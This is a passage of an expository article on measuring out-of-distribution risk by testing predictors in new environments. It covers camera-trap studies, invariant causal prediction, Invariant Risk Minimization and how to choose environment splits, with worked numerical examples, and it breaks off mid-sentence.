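# Testing a predictor trained in one environment on another to measure out-of-distribution risk

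## Predictors, environments and out-of-distribution risk

Out-of-distribution risk is a predictor's expected loss under a distribution other than the one that produced its training data. A predictor is any function that guesses an outcome from inputs, such as a species from a photograph, a diagnosis from a patient's measurements or a price from the terms of a lottery. To estimate the risk, researchers train the predictor in one environment, such as a hospital, a camera site or a dataset, and measure its error in another. Many papers call an environment a "domain". The error matters to anyone who wants to use the predictor somewhere new. It also gives limited evidence of whether the predictor relies on causes of the outcome or on coincidences specific to the training environment.

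One example uses camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists fix in one spot to photograph wildlife. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a neural network to tell 15 classes of animal apart, using images from ten of 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They then tested it on images taken at the same ten sites on other days, and on images from nine new sites. The network's top guess was wrong for 19.06% of images from the familiar sites and 41.04% of images from the new ones. All the sites lie in one region with the same animals, and the overall mix of classes was similar in the two groups, so Beery and colleagues think the class mix probably does not explain the higher error rate.

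The background is a likely cause, because a fixed camera photographs nearly the same scene every time. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) points out that training doesn't specify which part of the picture matters, so such a classifier learns something about backgrounds along with the animals. When Beery and colleagues trained a network on images cropped to a box around the animal, errors fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 11, which fits the background explanation, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting, camera angle and the scenery left inside the box could all contribute.

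According to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), most earlier systems for labelling camera-trap images had used the same camera locations for training and testing. Those tests could not show how well the systems would label images from new locations.

### Risk under one distribution and under another

The notation here follows Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis. An environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P^e$ of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a non-negative number to each pair of prediction and true outcome; for species labels it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

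$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the error rate. In-distribution error is the average loss on held-out data from the training environment, and it estimates the risk in that environment. Transfer error is the average loss of the same predictor in a different environment, and the transfer gap is transfer error minus in-distribution error. For the full camera-trap images the gap is about 22 points. (Beery and colleagues saved one version of the network for each kind of test, choosing each with validation images of the matching kind. A single network chosen at the familiar sites would probably show a somewhat wider gap.)

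Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. If those data come from a distribution $P$, then out-of-distribution risk is what Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write as the expected loss under a different distribution $P^\dagger$:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}_{P^\dagger}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{P^\dagger(X,Y)}\left[\mathrm{loss}(Y, g(X))\right]$$

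Here $g$ is the trained predictor. Only the distribution that supplies the cases changes between the two settings; $g$ and the loss stay the same. A predictor therefore has a separate out-of-distribution risk for each $P^\dagger$, and a claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" means little until someone specifies the distributions.

One answer is to name a whole class of distributions and take the worst. Schölkopf and colleagues use the class $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{G}}$ of distributions that interventions on a causal graph $\mathcal{G}$ can produce. A causal graph is a diagram of which variables cause which, and an intervention changes some of the variables or mechanisms in it while leaving the rest alone. Moving a camera, for example, changes the scenery without changing what a coyote looks like. The worst-case risk is then

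$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}_{\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{G}}}(g) = \max_{P^\dagger \in \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{G}}} \mathbb{E}_{P^\dagger(X,Y)}\left[\mathrm{loss}(Y, g(X))\right]$$

Without the restriction to a class, the maximum would include environments in which every label has been swapped, and no predictor could do well. Arjovsky, who uses the same maximum, acknowledges that some environments are noisier than others and that the noisiest can dominate it. Two predictors that tie in that environment then get the same score, even if one is worse everywhere else. An average weighted by each environment's probability would avoid this, but people seldom know those probabilities well enough to specify them.

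### Why held-out data from the same environment are not enough

A held-out sample from the training environment is drawn from $P$, so the average loss on it converges to the risk under $P$ as the sample grows. The calculation does not involve $P^\dagger$, so a larger sample only makes the estimate of the risk under $P$ more precise.

A small example from Arjovsky's thesis makes the danger concrete. Generate data in three steps, where each "noise" is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

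$$X_1 = \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise}$$

The input $X_1$ helps to cause the outcome $Y$, while $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The number $\beta$ differs from one environment to the next, and everything else stays put. Suppose the training environment has $\beta = 10$ and the loss is squared error. The best predictor there uses both inputs and leans heavily on $X_2$; it works out as $(X_1 + 10X_2)/101$. The alternative is to ignore $X_2$ and predict $X_1$. Arjovsky's equations then imply these risks:

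| Predictor | $\beta = 10$ (training) | $\beta = 11$ | $\beta = 20$ | $\beta = -10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(X_1 + 10X_2)/101$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.95 | 7.89 |
| $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On held-out data from the training environment, the first predictor does better by a factor of about a hundred, and it is the better choice for that environment. But if $\beta$ can take any value, its worst-case risk is infinite. Arjovsky notes that $X_1$ alone is the only linear predictor with finite worst-case risk.

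A test at $\beta = 20$ exposes the problem, but a test at $\beta = 11$ does not, because the predictor that uses $X_2$ still does far better there. A second environment therefore supplies one sample of out-of-distribution risk. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, build this into their statistics by assuming that each environment's distribution is drawn from a population of distributions, and that individual observations are then drawn from that distribution. A million patient records from a second hospital determine the risk at that hospital very precisely, but they are still one draw from the population of hospitals. Beery and colleagues have nine draws, all from one region. Since each environment is a single draw, there is reason to test in several, or to train on several and test on one that was left out (held-out environment evaluation).

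Even this picture assumes that future environments come from the same population as the tested ones. Andrews and colleagues call the assumption restrictive and relax it later in their paper. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that if the observed environments do not cover the possible ones, the extra error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case.

### Three kinds of shift

Environments can differ in the inputs, in the frequency of outcomes, or in the relation between the two.

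- Input shift (often "covariate shift") changes $P(X)$ and leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ alone: one camera uses infrared and another a white flash, but a bobcat is a bobcat under both.
- Outcome-frequency shift ("label shift") changes $P(Y)$ and leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ alone: bobcats make up more of the pictures at one site than at another, though they look the same.
- Relation shift ("concept shift") changes $P(Y \mid X)$ itself: one hospital diagnoses a disease at a lower threshold than another, so the same measurements get a different label.

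A change in outcome frequency also changes $P(Y \mid X)$ through Bayes' rule, but anyone who knows the old and new frequencies can compute the correction. No such correction exists when a relation has changed in an unknown way.

Input shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, can cause most of the loss in accuracy when a predictor is used in a new environment. Andrews and colleagues predicted people's certainty equivalents, the sure sum that a person values as much as a given lottery, with data from different pools of subjects. Within a pool, flexible machine-learning methods predicted slightly better than standard economic models in most cases. Across pools, they were less reliable. For a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, the transfer error ranged from 1.02 to 6.42 times the best error achievable on the target data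 (5th to 95th percentile). For cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of choice under risk, the range was 1.02 to 2.62. But when Andrews and colleagues kept only samples that used the same lotteries, the ranges became nearly identical. The flexible methods' larger errors seem to have come mainly from lotteries unlike those in their training data. When people valued the same lotteries differently, the flexible methods transferred about as well as the economic models.

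The kind of shift depends partly on what one counts as the input. Arjovsky discusses a classifier that learns cows from pictures taken on green pasture and camels from pictures taken in deserts, and then fails on cows on a beach. If the input is the whole image, a cow on a beach is still a cow, so only $P(X)$ has changed. The relation between input and label has changed if the input is just the background colour, because beige used to indicate a camel and now sometimes indicates a cow. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is the useful one for a predictor that uses only the background.

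### Causal and spurious features

A feature is an input or a function of inputs, such as "green background" or "has a hump". A causal feature represents a cause of the outcome. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the outcome changes between environments. A predictor that relies on a spurious feature uses a shortcut. In the worked example, $X_1$ is causal and $X_2$ is spurious.

The direction of causation is less obvious with images. In Schölkopf and colleagues' example of handwritten digits, the label causes the image when someone writes out a given list of digits, but the image causes the label when someone labels existing images. Experts label camera-trap pictures by sorting them, so it is reasonable to treat the animal's visible shape as a cause of the label.

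The two terms are not exact opposites. If $\beta$ were 10 in every environment, $X_2$ would still be an effect of $Y$, not a cause, but its relation to $Y$ would never change, so comparing environments could not distinguish it from a cause. How far a stable relation supports a causal conclusion is a separate question.

The shortcuts a predictor learns also depend on its training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, studied CLIP, a family of models that learn from web images paired with captions. One CLIP model recognised polar bears in 97.62% of photographs with snow behind them and 70.91% of those with grass. Part of that drop arises because Wang and colleagues used the same model's accuracy to choose which animals and backgrounds to compare. But other CLIP models also did worse on the hard backgrounds. Across 45 kinds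 of animal, the largest model's accuracy fell from 87.57% on the easy backgrounds to 76.96% on the hard ones. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, lost less. The comparison favours them because the test set was assembled around CLIP's weaknesses, but it does suggest that the two kinds of training lead models to learn different shortcuts.

Newer systems still have this problem, though the evidence is mixed. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a baseline model that answers questions about images reported an absent object in 56% to 65% of controlled cases where only the object's usual surroundings remained. But *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) found several large pretrained models competitive with purpose-built methods on Spawrious, a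 test that shows dogs against misleading backgrounds. It attributes this partly to the many dog pictures in the pretraining data, which make the test "rather in-distribution". It can be hard to tell which environments are new to a model trained on much of the web.

### Origins of the test

Andrews and colleagues trace the question of how a model performs outside its original setting at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Economists of that period asked how "autonomous" a relation was, using a term from Ragnar Frisch. A speaker quoted in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* says the term originally meant a feature of the economy, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. Haavelmo made a related point in the same *Study week*. He suggested that the value of a parameter may connect the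 past to the future, rather than the expected value of $y$ for a given $x$, because that expected value depends on probability laws that can change. A regression fitted under $P$ can therefore fail under $P^\dagger$ even though an underlying parameter carries over.

Testing a predictor in a new environment is routine in medicine. Researchers who build a clinical prediction model, such as a score for the chance of dying within a month of admission, distinguish internal validation, which uses patients from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from other hospitals, countries or periods. Non-biological differences between these groups can also affect accuracy. Schölkopf and colleagues mention a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was less accurate in clinics in Thailand because of socio-economic factors.

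In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) ran the test on six image collections that computer vision researchers were then using to compare algorithms. They trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all six. For finding images that contain a car, the average score (measured as average precision, where higher is better) was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. They proposed several causes for the drop: collections over-represent certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers disagree about categories, and each collection has its own narrow range of examples of "not a car".

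Some classifiers scored higher on other image collections than on the one they were trained on. One that learned to find people from ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet's own test images and an average of 33.9% on the other collections, because two of them, Caltech-101 and MSRC, were much easier. The difference between a classifier's scores on its own collection and on others therefore reflects both the effect of changing collections and how hard the new test images are.

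## Why transfer error bears on whether features are causal

A camera-trap classifier that relies on the animal's shape should keep its accuracy at a new site, and one that relies on the background should lose it. This is the basic reason to treat transfer error as evidence about causes. But the difficulty of the new data moves the error too, as it did in Torralba and Efros's comparison. The inference from error to causes therefore needs four premises:

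1. The mechanism that produces the outcome from its causes is the same in both environments.
2. The spurious relations differ between the environments.
3. The inputs contain the causes that matter.
4. Nothing else explains the error.

Inferring a shortcut from a high transfer error requires assuming that the mechanism stayed the same, that no important cause is missing, and that nothing else raised the error. Inferring causal features from a low transfer error mainly requires assuming that the spurious relations changed. If those relations stayed the same, a shortcut works as well in the new environment as in the old one.

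### A three-variable example

The three-variable example from Arjovsky's thesis held the noise fixed and varied only $\beta$. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, vary the noise instead. Both can vary in the version below, which writes $c$ for $\beta$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise of variance } s, \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } s, \qquad X_2 = cY + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

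For example, $Y$ could be the severity of a disease, $X_1$ exposure to its cause, and $X_2$ a laboratory reading that the disease affects. Each hospital has its own $s$, which reflects how much its patients vary, and its own $c$, which reflects its laboratory equipment.

Suppose someone trains a predictor at a hospital with $s=1$ and $c=1$. Given $X_1$, the outcome lies around $X_1$ with variance 1, and $X_2$ lies around the outcome with variance 1. Least squares therefore weights the two inputs equally and predicts $X_1/2 + X_2/2$. At a hospital with other values of $s$ and $c$, the mean squared error of this predictor is

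$$\frac{s(1-c)^2 + s(2-c)^2 + 1}{4}$$

A predictor that uses only the cause predicts $Y = X_1$ and has an error of $s$. A third predictor always predicts 0, the mean of $Y$, so its error is the variance of $Y$, which is $2s$.

| Predictor | $s=1$, $c=1$ (training) | $s=4$, $c=1$ | $s=1$, $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1/2 + X_2/2$ | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

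At $c=-1$ the transfer test works as intended. The laboratory reading now falls as the disease gets worse, so the error of the predictor that uses it rises from 0.5 to 3.5, while the error of the predictor that uses only $X_1$ stays at 1.

At $s=4$ the transfer gap is misleading, because it is 3 for the causal predictor and only 0.75 for the one that uses the spurious feature. The best coefficient on $X_1$ alone is still exactly 1, so the causal predictor's extra error comes from the larger noise in $Y$, which cannot be predicted from $X_1$. The two-feature predictor avoids most of this increase because it also uses the laboratory reading, which reflects $Y$ itself, including the noise.

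Transfer excess corrects for this by subtracting the error of a predictor refitted at the new hospital on the same features. With both inputs, the refitted weights at $s=4$ are 1/5 and 4/5 and the error is 0.8, so the excess is $1.25 - 0.8 = 0.45$. With $X_1$ alone, refitting changes nothing, so the excess is 0. Ranking the two predictors by excess therefore correctly reflects how well their learned relations hold up. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a similar correction in robust training, where subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk keeps noisy environments from dominating.

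The excess is a poor guide to which predictor to use, though. At $s=4$, the two-feature predictor has the larger excess but less than a third of the causal predictor's error. With $s$ held at 1, the causal predictor has the lower error only if $c$ falls below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.62, so the laboratory reading is still worth using if its strength halves or doubles. At $c=1.5$, the two-feature predictor's error is 0.375, lower than in training, because the reading has become more informative. Its transfer gap is then negative, even though it relies on a relation that has changed.

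The constant predictor has zero excess at every hospital, because the mean of $Y$ is 0 everywhere and refitting cannot improve on it. Its gap at $c=-1$ is also zero, yet it has no causal content. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that a regression on no features is invariant but predicts weakly. A small excess is therefore evidence about causal features only if the predictor also does clearly better than a constant.

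### Invariant causal prediction

In the example, $X_1$ has zero excess because its relation to $Y$ is the same at every hospital. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a method for finding causes on this property. Write $S^*$ for the set of direct causes of $Y$. Their assumption is that in every environment $e$

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

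where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the causes, and both the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. The inputs may have any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes meet this condition if the environments arise from interventions on variables other than $Y$. The proof is short: an intervention replaces the equation of the variable it acts on, so as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$, the equation that produces $Y$ stays in place.

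Invariant causal prediction infers causes from invariance. It tests whether each subset of the inputs has the same relation to $Y$ in all environments, and reports only the inputs shared by every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most $\alpha$, then the true set of causes passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it passes, the shared inputs must all belong to it. The method therefore reports a false cause with probability at most $\alpha$, although it may report too few causes, or none. With a single environment it always reports none, because the empty set passes.

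One of the tests that Peters and colleagues propose is itself a transfer test. For a given set of inputs, it fits a least-squares regression on all environments except one, predicts the outcomes in the one left out, and computes

$$\frac{D^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} D}{\hat\sigma^2 n_e}$$

Here $D$ lists the $n_e$ prediction errors in the left-out environment, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the noise variance estimated from the other environments, and $\Sigma_D$ accounts for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The ratio compares the squared transfer error with the squared error expected if nothing had changed. With normally distributed noise, it follows an $F$ distribution, and a value too large for that distribution counts against the set. Unlike an ordinary transfer test, the procedure tests every subset of the inputs and needs a model of the noise.

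Applied to the three-variable example, with enough data to detect any difference, the method gives different answers for different changes of environment:

| Change from the training environment | No inputs | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ goes from 1 to −1 | pass | pass | fail | fail | none |
| Variance of $X_1$ goes from 1 to 4 | fail | pass | fail | pass | $X_1$ |
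| Both of these changes | fail | pass | fail | fail | $X_1$ |
| $s$ goes from 1 to 4 (both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$) | fail | fail | fail | fail | none |

Reversing $c$ exposes the shortcut but gives no evidence that $X_1$ is a cause, because the distribution of $Y$ does not change and so the empty set passes too. Peters and colleagues note that intervening on an effect of $Y$ only rules that effect out as a cause. Widening the spread of $X_1$ shows that $X_1$ matters but does not expose the shortcut, because the predictor $X_1/2 + X_2/2$ has the same error as in training, exactly 0.5.

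*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) gives two conditions on the environments. First, the relation between $Y$ and any set of features that contains a direct or indirect effect of $Y$ must change in some environment. Second, the same must be true of any set that omits a direct cause. If both conditions hold and nobody intervenes on $Y$, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the effects. They may also contain other variables, such as a cause of a cause, which add no information about $Y$ once its direct causes are known. A feature in an invariant set is therefore not necessarily a direct cause, and only the smallest invariant set consists of direct causes alone.

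Either condition can fail in ordinary data. Patel gives the example of an outcome that saturates. If one cause already pushes the outcome to its maximum, changing the others has no visible effect. Peters and colleagues give sufficient conditions for linear models with normal noise, one of which is a separate intervention on every input. For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

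When $s$ changes, the noise in $Y$ changes too. That violates the method's assumption, so it fails cautiously, rejecting every set and reporting no causes. In simulations with 100 kinds of linear model and 1,000 data sets for each, the method kept its rate of false causes at or below the intended 5%, while every rival's rate reached 40% or more. But it missed more true causes as a result. It recovered the exact set of causes most often for 23 of the 100 kinds of model, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a rival designed for non-normal data.

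The guarantee also depends on a sound test of invariance, which is hard to build without assuming a simple form for the relation. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs wrongly rejected invariant sets in 49.3% and 100% of cases, when the intended rate was 5%.

Peters and colleagues applied the test to yeast, using measurements from normal yeast and from strains with one gene deleted. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in the altered strains than in normal yeast, so the empty set of predictors failed. Once they took into account the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two groups. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause, but the method would report it as a cause only if every set that passed included it.

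### Invariant Risk Minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and the number of subsets to test doubles with each one added. Neither requirement suits photographs, where the inputs are thousands of pixels and the causes are things such as an animal's shape. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a feature map $\Phi$, a function that turns the raw input into features. They require that one final predictor $w$ on top of those features be optimal in every training environment at once:

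$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $w \circ \Phi$ means computing the features and then applying $w$ to them. The constraint requires those features to have zero transfer excess, meaning that refitting the final predictor in any of the environments brings no improvement. Minimising the ordinary error rules out constant features.

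With squared error, the constraint requires the average outcome for a given feature value to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. This is weaker than the condition of Peters and colleagues, who also require the noise to stay the same. When $s$ changes from 1 to 4, the weaker condition correctly accepts $X_1$ alone, whose coefficient is 1 in both environments. It rejects $X_2$ alone, whose coefficient moves from 2/3 to 8/9, and the two features together, whose weights move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/5 and 4/5.

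*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) defines a linear predictor as invariant if its mean squared error is the same in every environment. By that definition, $X_1$ passes when $c$ changes but fails when $s$ changes, because its errors are then 1 and 4, even though the slope relating it to the outcome stays the same. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also uses differences in risk, but it interprets its results causally only under the added conditions that the average outcome given its causes and a quantity computed from the residuals are both invariant.

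According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant across all valid environments if and only if it uses just the direct causes of $Y$. A valid environment leaves the average of $Y$ given its causes unchanged and keeps the noise in $Y$ within bounds. Any actual study has only a few environments, and a predictor that is invariant across those may not be invariant across the rest. For linear features, they prove that it will be if the environments are varied enough and number more than $d - r + d/r$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the number of independent features kept. Two inputs and one feature would require more than three environments. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they have no such proof for non-linear features, and later researchers found that the practical version of their method often fails to produce an invariant predictor.

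### Testing the premises

A fixed mechanism is plausible when the outcome is a physical fact and less so when it is a human judgement. Even a predictor that uses only the causes of a disease will make more errors at a hospital with a different diagnostic threshold. Peters and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when there are many environments. They assume that the mechanism changed in at most a certain number of them, and accept a set of features if its relation to the outcome holds in all the others. This doesn't work with only two environments, so a change of mechanism can't be distinguished from a shortcut.

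A large change in a spurious relation may not raise the error. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, then flipped the label for a quarter of the images. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only the colour therefore has an error rate of 20% in the first training environment and 10% in the second, while the best classifier that uses only the digit has an error rate of 25% in both.

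Testing transfer between the two training environments would rank the shortcut first and give it a negative gap. Its excess, measured by error rate, would be zero because a colour classifier refitted in the second environment makes the same predictions. A loss that scores predicted probabilities would detect the change from 80% to 90% agreement. Error rates reveal the shortcut only in the reversed environment, where it gets 90% of the images wrong.

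Some non-causal relations are the same in all the available environments. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists a hidden common cause, camera artefacts and annotation conventions as possible sources of such relations. If every hospital in a study used scanners from the same manufacturer, a mark left by the scanner could help prediction at all of them.

A purely causal predictor can fail if an important cause is missing from its inputs. Suppose $Y = X_1 + H + \text{noise}$, where nobody records $H$ and both $H$ and the noise have variance 1. If the average of $H$ is 0 in the training environment and 2 in the new one, the mean squared error of the predictor $Y = X_1$ rises from 2 to 6. A predictor refitted in the new environment would add 2 to every prediction and bring the error back to 2. The excess error is therefore 4, even though $X_1$ is a cause and its effect on $Y$ has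 not changed. This problem is harder to rule out with photographs, because nobody has a list of the causes to check the features against.

Many things besides the features can change the error. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, point out that a change in outcome frequencies alters the risk even where no spurious relation exists, and limit their theory to shifts that keep the frequencies fixed. If a classifier misses 20% of bobcats and wrongly reports a bobcat in 5% of other pictures, its error rate is 6.5% at a site where bobcats make up a tenth of the pictures and 12.5% at one where they make up half, even if each kind of animal looks the same at both sites.

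Error can also come from input values that the training data did not cover. Suppose the outcome is exactly $X^2$, and someone fits a straight line to cases with $X$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean squared error is about 0.006. On cases with $X$ spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is about 1.34, roughly 240 times as high. A line refitted to the new cases has the same error there as the old line had in training, so nearly all of the 1.34 is excess. Yet the only input is the cause, and its relation to the outcome is the same in both ranges. Patel argues similarly that invariance has meaning only for input values that occur in all the environments being compared. A high excess can therefore mean that the predictor used the right input but approximated its relation to the outcome poorly, which may be what happened to the random forests that Andrews and colleagues tested on unfamiliar lotteries.

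### Low regret under every shift

A predictor that passes one transfer test may still rely on shortcuts. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what follows if a system does well under a very large set of shifts. Their agent sees some inputs, makes a decision, such as a prediction, and receives a score. Its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best achievable in the shifted environment with the same inputs. Regret is close to transfer excess, since both compare performance with what is achievable in the new environment.

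The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing it at one value or adding a constant to it. The theorem covers tasks where the decision does not influence the variables that determine the score, and where at least some shifts change which decision is best. For almost all such tasks, if an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture of local interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. For small $\delta$ the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and with zero regret the reconstruction is exact. Richens and Everitt prove this by mixing interventions in varying proportions and finding the proportions at which the best decision switches, which determine the causal graph and its probabilities. They also prove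 the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The agent in the theorem may be told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a certain treatment. To adjust without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem also covers an agent that does well without being told, since it would do equally well if it were told and ignored the information.

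A causal model is different from a predictor that uses only causal features. In the three-variable example, the best prediction at a hospital with known $s$ and $c$ is

$$\frac{X_1 + s\,c\,X_2}{1 + s\,c^2}$$

An agent with zero regret must produce these weights for every $s$ and $c$. It relies heavily on the laboratory reading, and adjusts that reliance using the information that the reading is an effect of the disease. The predictor $Y = X_1$ has an error of 1 in the training environment, where the lowest possible error is 0.5, so its regret there is 0.5. Richens and Everitt's theorem therefore does not imply that a predictor that transfers well has discarded its spurious features.

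The theorem also requires far more shifts than any ordinary transfer test provides, including interventions on every variable that affects the score, even those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it. A researcher who tested an agent at five hospitals that differ mainly in their scanners would find out very little about what it has learned of the disease.

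### Valid inferences from high and low transfer error

A high transfer error shows that the predictor does badly in the new environment, and the difference between transfer error and training error shows how much worse it does there than in training. Neither supports a conclusion about whether the features are causal, because both also depend on how hard it is to predict in the new environment.

A high excess is better evidence. If a predictor used only causal features and had learned their relation to the outcome correctly, and if all four premises held, its excess would be zero apart from sampling error. A clearly positive excess therefore means that at least one of these conditions is false. The predictor may rely on a shortcut, but it is also possible that the mechanism changed, a cause is missing, or the predictor learned the relation badly. An investigator who can rule out the other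 explanations may conclude that the predictor uses a shortcut, which is the only causal conclusion that a high excess supports.

Low transfer error, however, does not show that a predictor's features are causal. Causal features lead to a low excess under the premises, but so do stable shortcuts and constant predictions. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, find the same asymmetry when they train features to satisfy the statistical independences that causal features satisfy. A predictor that violates those independences will have higher risk in at least one distribution that their causal graph allows. But they describe the constraints as necessary, not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy all of them and still use non-causal features. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from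 Multi-environment Data* (2026) likewise treats an invariant set of inputs as only a candidate for the set of causes.

A low error supports a narrower conclusion when the investigator knows that a particular spurious relation changed a great deal. In the three-variable example with $s=1$, reversing $c$ from 1 to −1 raises the mean squared error of any predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ by $4b(2-a)$. If $a$ is near 1 and the error rises by less than 0.1, then $b$, the weight on the laboratory reading, is at most about 0.025. (The rise would also be zero at $a=2$, but such a predictor has an error of at least 2 and is no better than a constant.) A small gap after a known reversal, together with a reasonable error, is good evidence that the predictor hardly uses that shortcut, but it provides no evidence about shortcuts that stayed the same.

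Showing that a feature is a cause requires environments that differ in that feature while the mechanism stays fixed. Every set of inputs that omits the feature must also fail, as happened when the spread of $X_1$ widened. Even then, the conclusion holds only if no hidden cause shifts along with the feature.

Whether features are causal matters most to the choice of predictor when future environments could differ widely. If the next hospital's laboratory equipment will resemble the current one's, the predictor that uses the laboratory reading is the better choice, even though the reading is an effect of the disease. For wider differences, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes a result for linear models in which the causal coefficients minimise the worst squared error over a broad class of environments. Veitch and colleagues show that some kinds of invariance do not minimise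 worst-case error in this way. Their example is a model that predicts how helpful readers find a product review but is not allowed to respond to the review's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A predictor that ignores everything sentiment influences discards that information, though it would help in every environment.

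## Choosing the environments and the split

How much we can learn about a predictor's features from a transfer error depends on how the environments differ, which the tester partly decides by choosing how to group the data. Any recorded attribute can define the groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with realistic changes of environment, each grouped differently, such as tissue slides by hospital, wildlife photographs by camera, product reviews by writer, and computer code by project. The slides come from five hospitals, while a dataset of molecules has 120,084 environments, one for each scaffold (core structure).

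A useful grouping reflects how future cases will differ from the training data. For example, a developer who wants to sell a predictor to new hospitals should group patients by hospital, while one who will keep using it at the same hospitals should train on earlier years and test on later ones. Random groups have the same distribution, so testing across them only estimates in-distribution error.

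Koh and colleagues separate tests on environments absent from the training data ("domain generalisation") from tests on environments that appear there in different proportions ("subpopulation shift"). They usually report the average error for new environments and the worst error for familiar ones. For example, a classifier of land use from satellite images was right for 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The lower figure is a useful warning about a neglected group, but it does not strictly measure transfer error, because the classifier had trained on both regions.

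*WILDS* also selects datasets in which accuracy drops substantially. It reports no appreciable drop on several others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places and one on judging the sentiment of reviews by different Yelp users. The drops in *WILDS* are therefore larger than a typical change of environment would produce.

Two hospitals can differ in many ways at once. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* (De Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) lists differences in patient characteristics, treatment, measurement methods, and the definitions of the inputs and the outcome. Someone who wants to know the error at the next hospital should leave all these differences in, because the next hospital will have them too. Testing for a particular shortcut instead requires two environments that differ in the suspect feature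 and little else. For example, the best pair for finding out whether a classifier relies on marks left by a scanner is two hospitals with different scanners, similar patients and the same diagnostic criteria.

### New kinds of input and changed correlations

Even when the suspect feature does differ, it can differ in two ways. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, call them diversity shift, where one environment contains feature values that the other lacks, and correlation shift, where the same values occur in both but go with different outcomes. Let $z$ be a feature that does not cause the outcome $y$, and let $p$ and $q$ be its distributions in the training and test environments. Write $S$ for the values of $z$ that occur in only one environment and $T$ for those that occur in both. Then

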